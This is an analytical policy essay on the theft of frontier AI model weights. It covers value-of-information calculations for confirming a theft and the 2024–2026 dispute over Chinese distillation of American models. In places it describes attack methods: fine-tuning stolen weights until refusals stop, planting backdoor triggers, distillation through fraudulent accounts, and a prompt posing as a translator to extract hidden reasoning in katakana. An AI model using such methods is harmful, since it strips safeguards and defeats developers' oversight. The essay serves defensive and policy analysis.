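# What it is worth to know that a rival holds stolen frontier AI weights

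## Stolen model weights and what there is to know about a theft

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, turns a text into numbers, combines them with its weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the output improves. The finished weights determine nearly everything the model can do, and they fit in a file. Anyone who copies the file has the model, and the developer still has it too.

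A state could therefore steal a rival's best model without the victim knowing. Officials and developers on the losing side could prepare as if the theft had happened, or they could use money, time and secret sources to find out whether it had. The better policy depends on what firm knowledge of a theft would let them do that assuming one would not.

### What a thief gets and what a thief still needs

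In a report on protecting model weights, the American research institute RAND (2024) explained why they matter more to a thief than other parts of an AI system. A thief avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run the stolen model, the thief then needs only computing power and the architecture, which is the arrangement of layers that the weights fit into. RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). It considered the architecture harder to protect than the weights, since an engineer can memorize it and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights.

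A stolen copy would lack most of the developer's safeguards. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, offers its strongest model as Claude Fable 5.1, which is open to the public, and as Claude Mythos 5.1, which only vetted customers can use. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September, the two have identical weights, so a thief who copied the public version's weights would have the restricted version as well. The versions differ in the safeguards that block dangerous requests in biology and cybersecurity. Classifiers, which are separate programs that screen traffic on servers the company controls, do much of the blocking. The model would still refuse some harmful requests because it was trained to, but whoever holds the weights can train it further until it stops refusing. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026)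 reported the same weakness in models whose developers publish their weights.

The developer would also be unable to see what people do with the stolen copy. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes groups that the company caught abusing Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. It could catch them because they were using its own service. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, his testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress, Lohn (2026) described a Chinese attacker that had strung together about twenty AI models to break into real targets. "We know that because they used Anthropic models to do it," he said. If the attacker had run a private copy on its own machines, Anthropic would have had no logs to read or account to suspend.

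A thief still needs hardware to run the weights. Serving a few users takes little, but running thousands of copies around the clock to hack or do research takes a data centre full of advanced chips. China is short of these, although Lohn noted that Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth. The thief also needs engineers to serve the model efficiently and build the tools around it. The weights do not include the algorithms and unwritten know-how that produced them, which Lohn treated as separate targets for theft, so the thief cannot simply make the next version. In April 2026 Lohn put Chinese models about half a year behind the American leaders. On that estimate, a stolen copy gives its holder the largest advantage in the first months, unless the holder uses it to speed up its own research.

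### Five questions in one

The claim "the rival has our model" combines at least five questions: whether anyone took anything, which version they took, who holds it now, whether the copy is running, and what it is used for. A defender can be nearly certain about one of them and ignorant of the rest. The first three concern possession, meaning that the rival has a working copy, and the last two concern use. Confirmation of any of the five means evidence strong enough for decision-makers to treat the matter as established, though they could still be wrong.

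Finding out whether anyone took the weights falls mainly to the developer's own investigators. The developer needs the answer to decide whether to hunt for an insider, which systems to rebuild, and whether to trust the same offices and cloud providers with the next model. The size of the weights makes a theft easier to detect. RAND estimated that frontier models, the most capable of their time, take up terabytes. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, alongside more than 100 other controls. A thief who could smuggle out one megabyte per second without raising an alarm would need about 23 days to move two terabytes, during which somebody may notice. Intruders can also gain access to a model without taking its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that contractors at outside data-labelling firms had used a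 stolen access key to send requests to its Mythos Preview model for about two weeks. They took no weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A rival model that behaves like an American one doesn't prove a theft either, since its makers may have trained it on the American model's answers, a practice known as distillation. To tell theft from distillation, investigators look for fingerprints, which are statistical patterns that one model inherits from another.

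It matters which version was stolen, because developers keep many. Anthropic takes snapshots of a model at various points in training and also makes "helpful-only" versions with no safeguards. Some models are only used internally. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that the company was making heavy internal use of an unreleased model that showed a "noticeable improvement" over its predecessors on many internal tasks. Outsiders could not have judged what a thief had gained by taking that model. A developer that knows which version was stolen still has the original, so it can measure exactly what the rival's copy can do, look for its blind spots, and decide whether to retire that version from sensitive work. It can also estimate how soon the copy will be outdated. Someone who took Mythos Preview in April 2026 would have been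 two releases behind by 1 September.

Any action against a particular party, such as sanctions, criminal charges, sabotage or a private diplomatic warning, depends on knowing who holds the copy, and a mistake means punishing someone who did nothing. Once copies circulate freely, there is little point in going after any one holder. RAND knew of one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had leaked and could not be recovered. The press reports it cited concern a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Neither leak was a theft by a state.

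A defender who knows whether the copy is running can tell how much time is left. Tighter export controls or a crackdown on smuggling might still hold back a rival that has the weights but lacks the chips to run them. A cautious rival might also study the model for months before using it for anything important. Lohn pointed out that Chinese authorities worry that foreign models may carry their makers' worldview or hidden triggers, and researchers have shown that as few as 250 planted documents can put a trigger into a model.

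The right defence depends on what the rival is using the copy for. If the rival is using it to find flaws in software, the urgent task is to fix them before the rival exploits them. If it is using the copy to develop weapons, different agencies would have to respond, and they would need intelligence on laboratories rather than networks. If the copy is speeding up the rival's own AI research, the main effect is on the race between the two countries, and American officials would have to decide whether to slow down, speed up or negotiate. This question is probably the hardest of the five to answer from outside, since most of the evidence would be on the rival's own computers.

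### How well developers guard their weights

RAND sorted protection for weights into five Security Levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. SL1 is meant to stop amateurs, and SL2 is meant to stop professional hackers looking for an easy target. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and ordinary insiders. SL4 should stop routine operations by the most capable states, and SL5 should stop those states' top-priority operations.

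On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of the two leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" there. Anthropic disputed the description, objecting that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems.

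That is a fair objection to a precise grade. Outside reviewers can miss existing controls as well as weaknesses. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and Reuters could not verify the story. But Anthropic had already given much the same answer to the question that matters most here, whether a capable state could get in.

Anthropic published a 186-page risk report on 14 August 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's reading of the document, summarises its appendix on weights. Anthropic's protections follow its own standard, ASL-3, which is separate from RAND's SL3 but aims at similar attackers: criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It explicitly excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers who string together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer currently meets the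 bar for defending against them. An earlier version of its policy, quoted in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, promised protection against state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, so the gap concerns states that target the company specifically, as those seeking its weights would.

The appendix lists ten controls, including approval by two people before anyone touches the weights and hourly re-authentication for privileged accounts. Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of them. It also expects the problem to get worse, because new data centres come online with uneven security and models improve faster than defences do. In addition, as developers make it harder to misuse or imitate their models through the ordinary service, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive. The report describes "moonshot" security research against the best-resourced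 attackers, quoted by thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, but only as a plan. According to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Rosen says closing the gap would require steps such as cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access, all of which could slow the development of new models.

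### Assuming theft, or paying to find out

An old rule of thumb in computer security, "assume breach", is to design a system as if an intruder were already inside. The main reason to apply it to weights is that they are weakly protected, but there are others. The motive to steal them is growing. Lohn told the commission that China had limited reasons to steal AI until recently, and that this was changing because the best models now give an edge in hacking. When he spoke, Mythos was not open to the public, so China could learn what it could do only by stealing it. The weights are also stored outside the developer's own offices. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that a company's weights are at most as safe as the cloud providers that host them. Finally, foreign intelligence services are already trying to steal them. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs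 hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reported on a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room and on Anthropic's warning to investors that people seeking jobs under false identities had targeted it and would continue to.

A developer's statement that it has seen no theft should also reassure outsiders only a little, especially when the suspected thief is a first-rate intelligence service. Two lapses that didn't involve weights suggest that a theft could go unnoticed too. Anthropic found out about the contractors' access in April 2026 from an outside tip. The August report describes a longer failure, in which traffic from outside vendors ran for eleven months without the filters against biological misuse. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught.

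The last argument for preparing before there is proof of a theft is that waiting loses months if the theft did happen, and nobody can take the copy back. If it didn't happen, the defender has wasted some money, though much of the work, such as repairing software, is worth doing anyway.

None of this shows that a theft has taken place, and the chance that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights may be much lower than the chance that it could. As of early December 2026, no government or developer is known to have publicly confirmed such a theft by a state. Even the newest coverage, such as *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), published by the Israeli news site ynet on 6 December, treats theft as a risk rather than something that has happened. The public record is a poor guide, since a victim might not know and an intelligence agency that did know might have good reason to keep quiet. But there are also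 other reasons to doubt that a theft has occurred. Lohn described China's incentives as mixed. Its government blocks American AI services and has encouraged firms to use domestic chips even when this leads to shortages, and much of what a stolen model could do may be available more cheaply through distillation.

A policy of assuming theft works best for measures that would help against any thief, or even if there were no thief. These include repairing software, guarding the next model better, and planning for a rival with abilities close to one's own. The policy helps much less with responses that make sense only against a known thief or a known stolen model. A government cannot sanction a country it hasn't identified, and a developer would have nothing to sell if it retired every version that might have leaked.

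An investigation is meant to fill that gap, but it carries risks as well as the expense of analysts' salaries. A false positive, a report of a theft that did not occur, could set off sanctions or sabotage against an innocent government. Acting on a correct report can expose the agent or the intercept behind it and end the flow of information just when it is most useful. A defender can also combine the two policies by starting broad defences at once while the search continues. The search is then worthwhile only if some possible finding would change what the defender does next. Economists measure this benefit as the value of information.

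## A worked calculation of what confirmation is worth

To value a piece of evidence, a decision-maker compares two expected losses, each an average of the possible losses weighted by their probabilities. The first is the expected loss from the best action she could take now. The second is the expected loss if she could see the evidence first and then choose the best action given what it showed. The first minus the second is the value of information, and she should pay no more than that for the evidence. The American engineer Ronald Howard set out the method in his 1966 paper "Information Value Theory", using the example of a company that wants to know its competitors' lowest bid before making its own.

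The economist Hirshleifer (1971) wrote in *The Private and Social Value of Information* that "information is of value only if it can affect action." Oldham's *A Value for Information*, a declassified CIA article, measured intelligence by the damage it would avert in a simulated war with the Soviet Union. Oldham had the American side aim its weapons using an estimate that was wrong by a chosen amount, then compared the damage to the United States with the damage when the estimate was right. Locating Soviet missile sites more precisely helped until the average error fell to about 1,500 feet, after which greater precision averted no further damage. When Oldham assumed much weaker but more accurate American warheads and much tougher Soviet sites, that limit fell to about 300 feet. The value of better location data therefore depended on the weapons it would guide. Similarly, a government with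 no targeted response would gain little from learning who stole a model.

### Three possible actions

The numbers in this example are invented and only illustrate the method. A government thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival has stolen the weights of a leading model. It can carry on as normal, harden its defences (the policy of assumed theft), or make a targeted response, such as sanctions or sabotage against the rival. The table gives the loss from each action on a scale where 100 is the harm from a theft that nobody prepares for.

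| Action | Loss if there was a theft | Loss if there was none | Expected loss at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal posture | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Hardened posture | 50 | 10 | 22 |
| Targeted response | 35 | 75 | 63 |

Hardening halves the harm from a theft but wastes 10 if there was none. The targeted response works better against a real thief but loses 75 if the rival is innocent. Most of that loss comes from escalation, as the rival retaliates against a response it did nothing to provoke.

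Without evidence, the government should harden. Its expected loss is then 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 10 = 22, lower than for either other action.

If the government could learn the truth for certain before choosing, it would make the targeted response when there was a theft and carry on as normal when there was none. Its expected loss would be 0.3 × 35 + 0.7 × 0 = 10.5. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 22 − 10.5 = 11.5. Most of this comes from learning that there was no theft, which saves the 10 that hardening would have wasted. This happens 70% of the time, so it contributes 7. The other 4.5 comes from learning that there was a theft, which happens 30% of the time and saves 15 by letting the government replace hardening with the targeted response.

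Both parts depend on debatable assumptions. If all hardening were worth doing even without a thief, as repairing software is, none of it would be wasted, so the 7 would disappear and perfect knowledge would be worth only 4.5. The 4.5 would also disappear if sanctions and sabotage did no more against a real thief than hardening does. And if the losses build up evenly over a year and the truth comes out after six months, the knowledge is worth half as much, because the government has to harden until then anyway.

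The units are arbitrary, but a government could convert them into money. Oldham proposed valuing intelligence at the cost of the extra weapons that would reduce damage by the same amount. For stolen weights, the equivalent is the cost of the extra defences that would cut the expected loss from 22 to 10.5 without anyone learning whether the rival holds the weights.

### What an unreliable report is worth

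Real intelligence is imperfect, so suppose the government has a source that raises an alarm in 80% of cases where there was a theft and 10% of cases where there was none. The chance of a correct alarm is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the chance of a false one is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. After an alarm, the probability of a theft is 0.24 / 0.31, or about 77%.

A 77% probability of theft is too low to justify the targeted response. Compared with hardening, that response saves 15 if the rival is guilty and loses an extra 65 if it is innocent, so it is better only when the probability of theft is above 65 / (65 + 15), or 81.25%. After an alarm, the government should therefore keep hardening, as it would have done without the source. The source helps only when it raises no alarm. The probability of theft then falls to about 9%, and because normal operations beat hardening whenever the probability is below one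 in six, the government can stop hardening. This saves 3.3 on average, which is the whole value of the source.

If the source raises false alarms in only 5% of cases, an alarm lifts the probability to 87%, and the targeted response makes sense.

| | 10% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of theft after an alarm | 77% | 87% |
| Best action after an alarm | Harden | Targeted response |
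| Probability of theft after silence | 9% | 8% |
| Best action after silence | Normal posture | Normal posture |
| Value of the source | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Value if the government never trusts silence | 0 | 1.3 |

The last row matters most for AI weights. A lack of signs of theft proves little when the rival has a first-rate intelligence service, so a government may decide to keep its defences up regardless. It then gains nothing from evidence that no theft occurred. A source with 10% false positives becomes worthless, and one with 5% is worth only 1.3. A government that firmly assumes theft should therefore pay only for evidence strong enough to justify a targeted response.

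For that purpose, avoiding false alarms matters more than catching every theft. With a 10% false-positive rate, an alarm even from a source that never missed a theft would raise the probability of theft to only 81.1%, just short of the threshold. If the source caught 80% of thefts, the government could act on an alarm once the false-positive rate fell below about 8%. Catching more thefts makes silence more reassuring. If the source caught only half of them, with a 10% false-positive rate, the probability of theft after silence would still be about 19%, and the government would harden whether or not the source raised an alarm.

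A milder response needs less proof. If a private diplomatic warning scores 5 higher than hardening when the rival is guilty and 5 lower when it is innocent, the government should send the warning once a theft is more likely than not.

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) uses the same kind of threshold in a mathematical model of cyberattacks and separates three mistakes: seeing an attack when there was none, missing a real one, and blaming the wrong attacker. The example above leaves out the third because it has only one suspect. If the government is 87% sure of a theft, and 90% sure that this rival was behind any theft, it is only about 79% sure that the rival is guilty. That is back below the threshold, provided that blaming the wrong attacker does as much harm as a false alarm. American investigators made this mistake in 1998, when they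 first blamed Iraq for intrusions into military computers that turned out to be the work of three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

### How the starting estimate changes the answer

The 30% was a guess, and officials could reasonably disagree about it. The next table shows what perfect knowledge would be worth at other estimates.

| Chance of theft | Best action without evidence | Expected loss | Value of perfect knowledge |
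|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Normal posture | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | Normal posture | 10 | 6.5 |
| 30% | Harden | 22 | 11.5 |
| 50% | Harden | 30 | 12.5 |
| 81.25% | Harden or respond | 42.5 | 14.1 |
| 95% | Targeted response | 37 | 3.8 |
| 100% | Targeted response | 35 | 0 |

Confirmation is worth nothing to a government that is already certain. It is worth most when the government puts the probability that the rival holds the weights at 81.25%, because it is then torn between hardening and a targeted response, and a mistake either way would do serious harm.

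The source of the knowledge's value also changes with the probability of theft. At 30%, the government gains more from the chance of learning that the rival doesn't have the weights than from the chance of learning that it does. At 40%, the two contribute equally. At 80%, nearly all the value comes from confirming the theft, which would permit a response that was too risky before. Above 81.25%, the government would respond even without further evidence, so perfect knowledge is useful only for preventing it from punishing an innocent rival.

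The value of perfect knowledge rises only from about 11 to 14 as the estimated chance of theft goes from 17% to 81%, so officials who disagree about that chance may still agree to investigate. Their initial estimates matter more when the source is unreliable, because the same alarm that leaves one official at 77%, below the threshold, might take a more suspicious colleague past it.

### When to risk the source

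A government that may lose its source by responding has to weigh that loss against what the response saves. Even when the theft is certain, the targeted response saves only 15 compared with hardening (a loss of 35 instead of 50). If responding would destroy a source whose future reports are worth more than 15, the government should harden and keep quiet. This limit drops quickly as doubt grows. When the probability of theft is 87%, the response is only 4.8 better than hardening on average, so even a source worth 5 is too valuable to lose. Acting on news that there was no theft is less of a risk to the source, because the government can relax its defences without accusing anybody.

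The limit of 15 assumes that a response would destroy the source and that the source would otherwise survive, but neither is certain. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, worked out when an attacker should use a secret way into a computer system, given that doing so may expose it. They compared the problem to deciding when to use a double agent. In their model, stealth is the probability that a resource will still work next year if it is used now, and persistence is the probability that it will still work next year if it is not.

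Using the resource brings a gain today and leaves its future value multiplied by its stealth. Waiting brings no gain today and leaves the future value multiplied by its persistence. The owner should therefore use it when

gain today > discount factor × (persistence − stealth) × future value.

The discount factor, for which Axelrod and Iliev used 0.9, accounts for a benefit being worth less next year than now. Suppose an agent's future reports are worth 40, and he has an 80% chance of surviving the year if the government does nothing and a 40% chance if it acts on his report. Acting lowers his chance of survival by 0.4, which reduces the expected value of his future reports by 0.9 × 0.4 × 40 = 14.4. That is slightly less than the 15 that acting saves, so the government should act, even though the agent's future reports are worth far more than 15.

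Axelrod and Iliev used a die to illustrate the effect of waiting. Each year's stakes are a roll from 1 to 6, and using the resource halves its chance of survival. If it has only a 10% chance of surviving the year unused, the owner should use it whatever the roll. If it is certain to survive unused, the owner should wait for a 4 or higher. The owner should be even more patient when a few rare events matter far more than the rest. In the case of stolen weights, an agent inside a rival's AI programme might last for years and later report the theft of a much more dangerous model, which is a reason to protect him now. But a stolen model becomes outdated within months, so a response to this theft cannot wait long.

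### When knowing can do harm

The calculation so far treats the theft as a chance event that has either happened or not, regardless of what the government knows. Under these conditions, free information cannot make the government worse off on average. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, traces the argument to the statisticians Leonard Savage and I. J. Good. A person who has the evidence can still do whatever she could have done without it, since, in Savage's words, she "is free to ignore the observation". At worst, the government hardens as it would have done anyway and still loses 22.

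Governments cannot always ignore what they learn. An alarm might leak, and politicians might feel compelled to retaliate even if the probability that the rival holds the weights is only 77%. Suppose they retaliate after every alarm, and officials never trust the absence of an alarm enough to relax. With 80% detection and a 10% false positive rate, the expected loss is 22.95, which is higher than with no source.

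Wheeler also disputes that the principle always holds for someone deciding alone. The proof requires a single probability for each event, but people often have only a range. An official might put the chance of theft between 10% and 50%. In the example, carrying on as normal is the better choice in part of that range, and hardening is better in the rest. New evidence can also widen the range, an effect called dilation. This limits the calculation, but a government can still check whether its choice would change anywhere within the range.

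Information does more damage when other people react to it. Wheeler describes a game by the economist Martin Osborne in which two players choose at the same time and there are two equally likely states. Player 1 can cooperate or play safe. If Player 1 cooperates, Player 2 can choose a fair option, which gives both players a payoff of 2, or one of two selfish options. Each selfish option gives Player 2 a payoff of 3 in one state and nothing in the other, and always leaves a cooperating Player 1 with nothing. When neither player knows the state, a selfish option is worth only 1.5 to Player 2 on average, so Player 2 chooses the fair one. Player 1 can therefore cooperate safely, and both get 2.

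Now Player 2 learns the state, and Player 1 knows that Player 2 has learned it. Player 2 would always pick the selfish option with a payoff of 3. Player 1 expects this and plays safe, which guarantees Player 1 a payoff of 1 and leaves Player 2 with at most 1.5. Both are worse off than before. Promising to ignore the information would not help Player 2, because Player 1 has no reason to believe the promise. Game Theory 101, an educational website, explains that ignorance can make a cooperative strategy credible and that private information can destroy that credibility.

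The same thing can happen with stolen weights. Suppose the rival, once it knows the government has found out, rushes to use the stolen model before sanctions take effect, and the government then loses 80 whatever it does. Perfect knowledge now leaves an expected loss of 0.3 × 80 = 24, compared with 22 for hardening without that knowledge, so the knowledge is worth −2. It becomes harmful once the rival's reaction pushes the loss after a theft above about 73. The government can avoid this by keeping its discovery secret, because the rival responds to what it thinks the government knows. *'I Don't Want to Know!'* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 1997) reached the same general conclusion, that what matters in games is what the players know about each other's knowledge. In its examples, information sometimes helps everyone, sometimes only one player, and sometimes nobody. The exception is a game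 in which one side's gain is always the other's loss and both sides hold the same beliefs. Rivalry over AI doesn't fit that exception, since escalation can hurt both countries.

A rival can also take advantage of knowing that the government will find out. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of two companies that make the same product. If they choose their output at the same time, they earn equal profits. If one chooses first and the other can see the choice, the leader produces more, and the follower has to cut back to keep the price from collapsing. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing. When the companies choose together, each makes 4 units and earns 16. When one moves first, it makes 6 and earns 18, while the other makes 3 and earns 9, which is 7 less than it earned when it couldn't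 see the leader's choice. A rival that had stolen a model might likewise build something around it that the government would rather accept than fight, and then make sure the government knew.

*Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020) analyses a game in which one player can buy a chance of seeing the other's move. A small chance benefits the buyer, but when information becomes too cheap, the opponent switches to a safer strategy and the buyer does worse than if no information had been for sale.

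Hirshleifer found a different kind of harm, which occurs when people learn an outcome before they have insured each other against it. In a simple example, one farmer's land yields 100 sacks of corn in a wet year and none in a dry one, while another's does the reverse. Before they know the weather, they can agree to split the harvest evenly, so that each is sure of 50 sacks. If they learn the weather before they agree, the lucky farmer has no reason to share. Hirshleifer showed that cautious people would pay to keep the forecast from coming out before they had traded. AI developers could similarly agree to share the cost of a future theft, but they would have to do it before anyone knew whose model had been stolen.

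Better evidence can even encourage the next theft. In the model by Baliga and colleagues, reducing false alarms strengthens deterrence, but some other improvements in attribution weaken it. In the earlier example, with 80% detection and 5% false positives, the government responds to every alarm. A thief has an 80% chance of facing a response and an innocent state a 5% chance, so stealing adds 75 percentage points to the risk. Suppose analysts learn to sort the alarms into two equal groups, one in which a theft is 99% likely and one in which it is about 76% likely. If the government responds only to the first group, it responds against far fewer innocent states, but a thief's chance of facing a response falls to about 45%. Some states that would have held back may then decide to steal, and the extra thefts could do more harm than the mistaken responses the government avoided.

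A government can limit this harm if it can bind itself in advance to a policy on when to retaliate, which need not mean threatening to retaliate after every alarm. In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), which opens with the theft of secret plans for a fighter jet, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky had already argued that the United States should hit back hard when it is clear who was responsible and hold back when it isn't.

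## Chinese distillation of American models, 2024 to 2026

No theft of frontier weights by a state has been publicly confirmed, so the closest real case is the dispute over distillation, a cheaper way to copy a model by training another on its answers. Between 2024 and 2026, American developers, and later American intelligence agencies, identified and publicly named Chinese companies that were distilling Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Some of the responses depended on knowing who was responsible, but a cautious company or government could have adopted the others on suspicion alone.

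### Copying answers instead of weights

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is common and often legitimate. Developers distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, and OpenAI offers tools that let customers do the same. The dispute is about companies that use fake accounts to distil a competitor's model, against the competitor's terms of use.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes four ways to use the stronger model. The copier can have it write practice problems and solutions. The copier can also trick it into revealing its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning before an answer, which many American developers hide. A third use is to remove errors and duplicates from training data. Finally, the copier can have the model grade a weaker model's attempts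 at hard tasks, then train the weaker model on the grades. Grading is especially useful for tasks such as rewriting a large program in another language, where only a very capable model can check whether an attempt has succeeded.

Copiers most want a model's hidden reasoning. According to 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, Anthropic measured how much this reasoning helps on SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software problems. A model distilled from the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, while one distilled from only summaries of it scored 71.8%, so hiding the full text hinders copiers but doesn't stop them.

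Distillation still gives a rival less than theft would. Someone who copies the weights gets the whole model at once, including abilities nobody has thought to ask about. A distiller needs its own model and chips to train it, mainly improves the skills it has chosen to ask about, and has to repeat the process for each new generation. But distillation suits China well because the American company's servers produce the training data, which leaves the distiller's scarce chips free for other work. Like a stolen copy, a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original safeguards.

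### From suspicion to a list of names

In 2024, Microsoft security researchers noticed people with apparent links to the Chinese company DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's service. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that seemed to rival OpenAI's o1 and had reportedly cost about $6 million to train. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* recounts both episodes.

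The developers presented their own evidence in February 2026. OpenAI told a House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to harvest its models' answers and had sent requests through third parties to get around its restrictions. Google described similar attempts on Gemini, including one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, but did not name the attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three companies: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot AI (3.4 million) and DeepSeek (150,000).

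Anthropic said it had identified each company with high confidence. Its investigators compared IP addresses and request metadata, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The metadata led to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic found it, and it moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

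The companies' gains are harder to estimate. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. A third of that would be about 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek is thought to have used in one stage of R1's training, not "orders of magnitude" more, as CNAS concluded. The three companies also did not take equal shares. If DeepSeek's exchanges were of average length, it took roughly 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens from Claude, less than it is thought to have used in that one stage. It may have taken far more from OpenAI.

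In a memorandum to the heads of federal agencies on 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused entities based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. He promised to warn American companies, help them coordinate and develop defences, and explore ways to hold the foreign entities accountable, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. The State Department also sent a cable asking American diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments. The cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar.

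On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the companies Anthropic had named in February, and dated the campaigns back to at least late 2024. They also identified which models particular companies had copied. For example, Moonshot had used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3, and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

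The agencies' only statement about the Chinese state's role was that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". As SecureWorld pointed out, they offered no direct evidence that Beijing had directed or coordinated the work. The finding might therefore justify penalizing a company, but it is a weak basis for retaliating against the government. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use. It promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese AI companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

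### Evidence of military use

The NSA argued in its notice about the distillation advisory that better Chinese models strengthen China's military and its cyberattacks, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*.

There is good evidence that the People's Liberation Army uses models from at least one of the accused companies. The Jamestown Foundation found dozens of army procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. CNAS describes a DeepSeek-powered system that a Chinese firm worked on with Unit 61716, which handles psychological warfare against Taiwan. American officials also allege that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support for military and intelligence operations. The contracts don't prove this, because DeepSeek publishes its weights and the army can run them without the company's help.

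The evidence that distillation improved these military systems is much weaker. CNAS explains that to measure the effect directly, researchers would have to train the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data. They have neither the model nor the data, and the experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models come closest to American ones on science and programming tests, where distillation may help most, but that may be because the companies focused their limited resources on those subjects.

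In the most concrete military case from this period, Chinese military researchers used Claude itself to write 16 tools for suppressing air defences, aimed at Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*. Anthropic could see that work because it took place on Anthropic's service. It could also see what the distillers took, but not what anyone later did with the models they trained.

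### How the developers responded

Anthropic first responded by closing accounts. To do this, it had to recognise behaviour typical of distillation, such as thousands of near-identical prompts from accounts that shared payment methods, but it did not have to know who was behind them. By October 2026 it had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack. Bans alone were a weak defence because the companies bought access through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced banned accounts with new ones.

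Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, describes stronger measures. New accounts can no longer edit the history of a conversation with the latest models, which copiers had done to try repeatedly to extract the models' hidden reasoning. Older models no longer have access to the reasoning of newer ones. Classifiers screen for attempts to extract the reasoning, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Customers who keep trying face tighter limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for requests that its safeguards block.

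Anthropic could apply all of these measures without knowing whether a customer worked for Alibaba. In this case, knowing how the copiers operated helped the defence more than knowing the company's name. *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026) describes an attack in which the copier told the model that it was an expert translator and asked it to turn its previous "working memory" into Japanese written only in katakana, a phonetic script. Anthropic's new classifiers have blocked requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language. A developer that merely assumed somebody was distilling its models could have hidden the reasoning, as Anthropic already did, but might not have anticipated a request to translate it into katakana.

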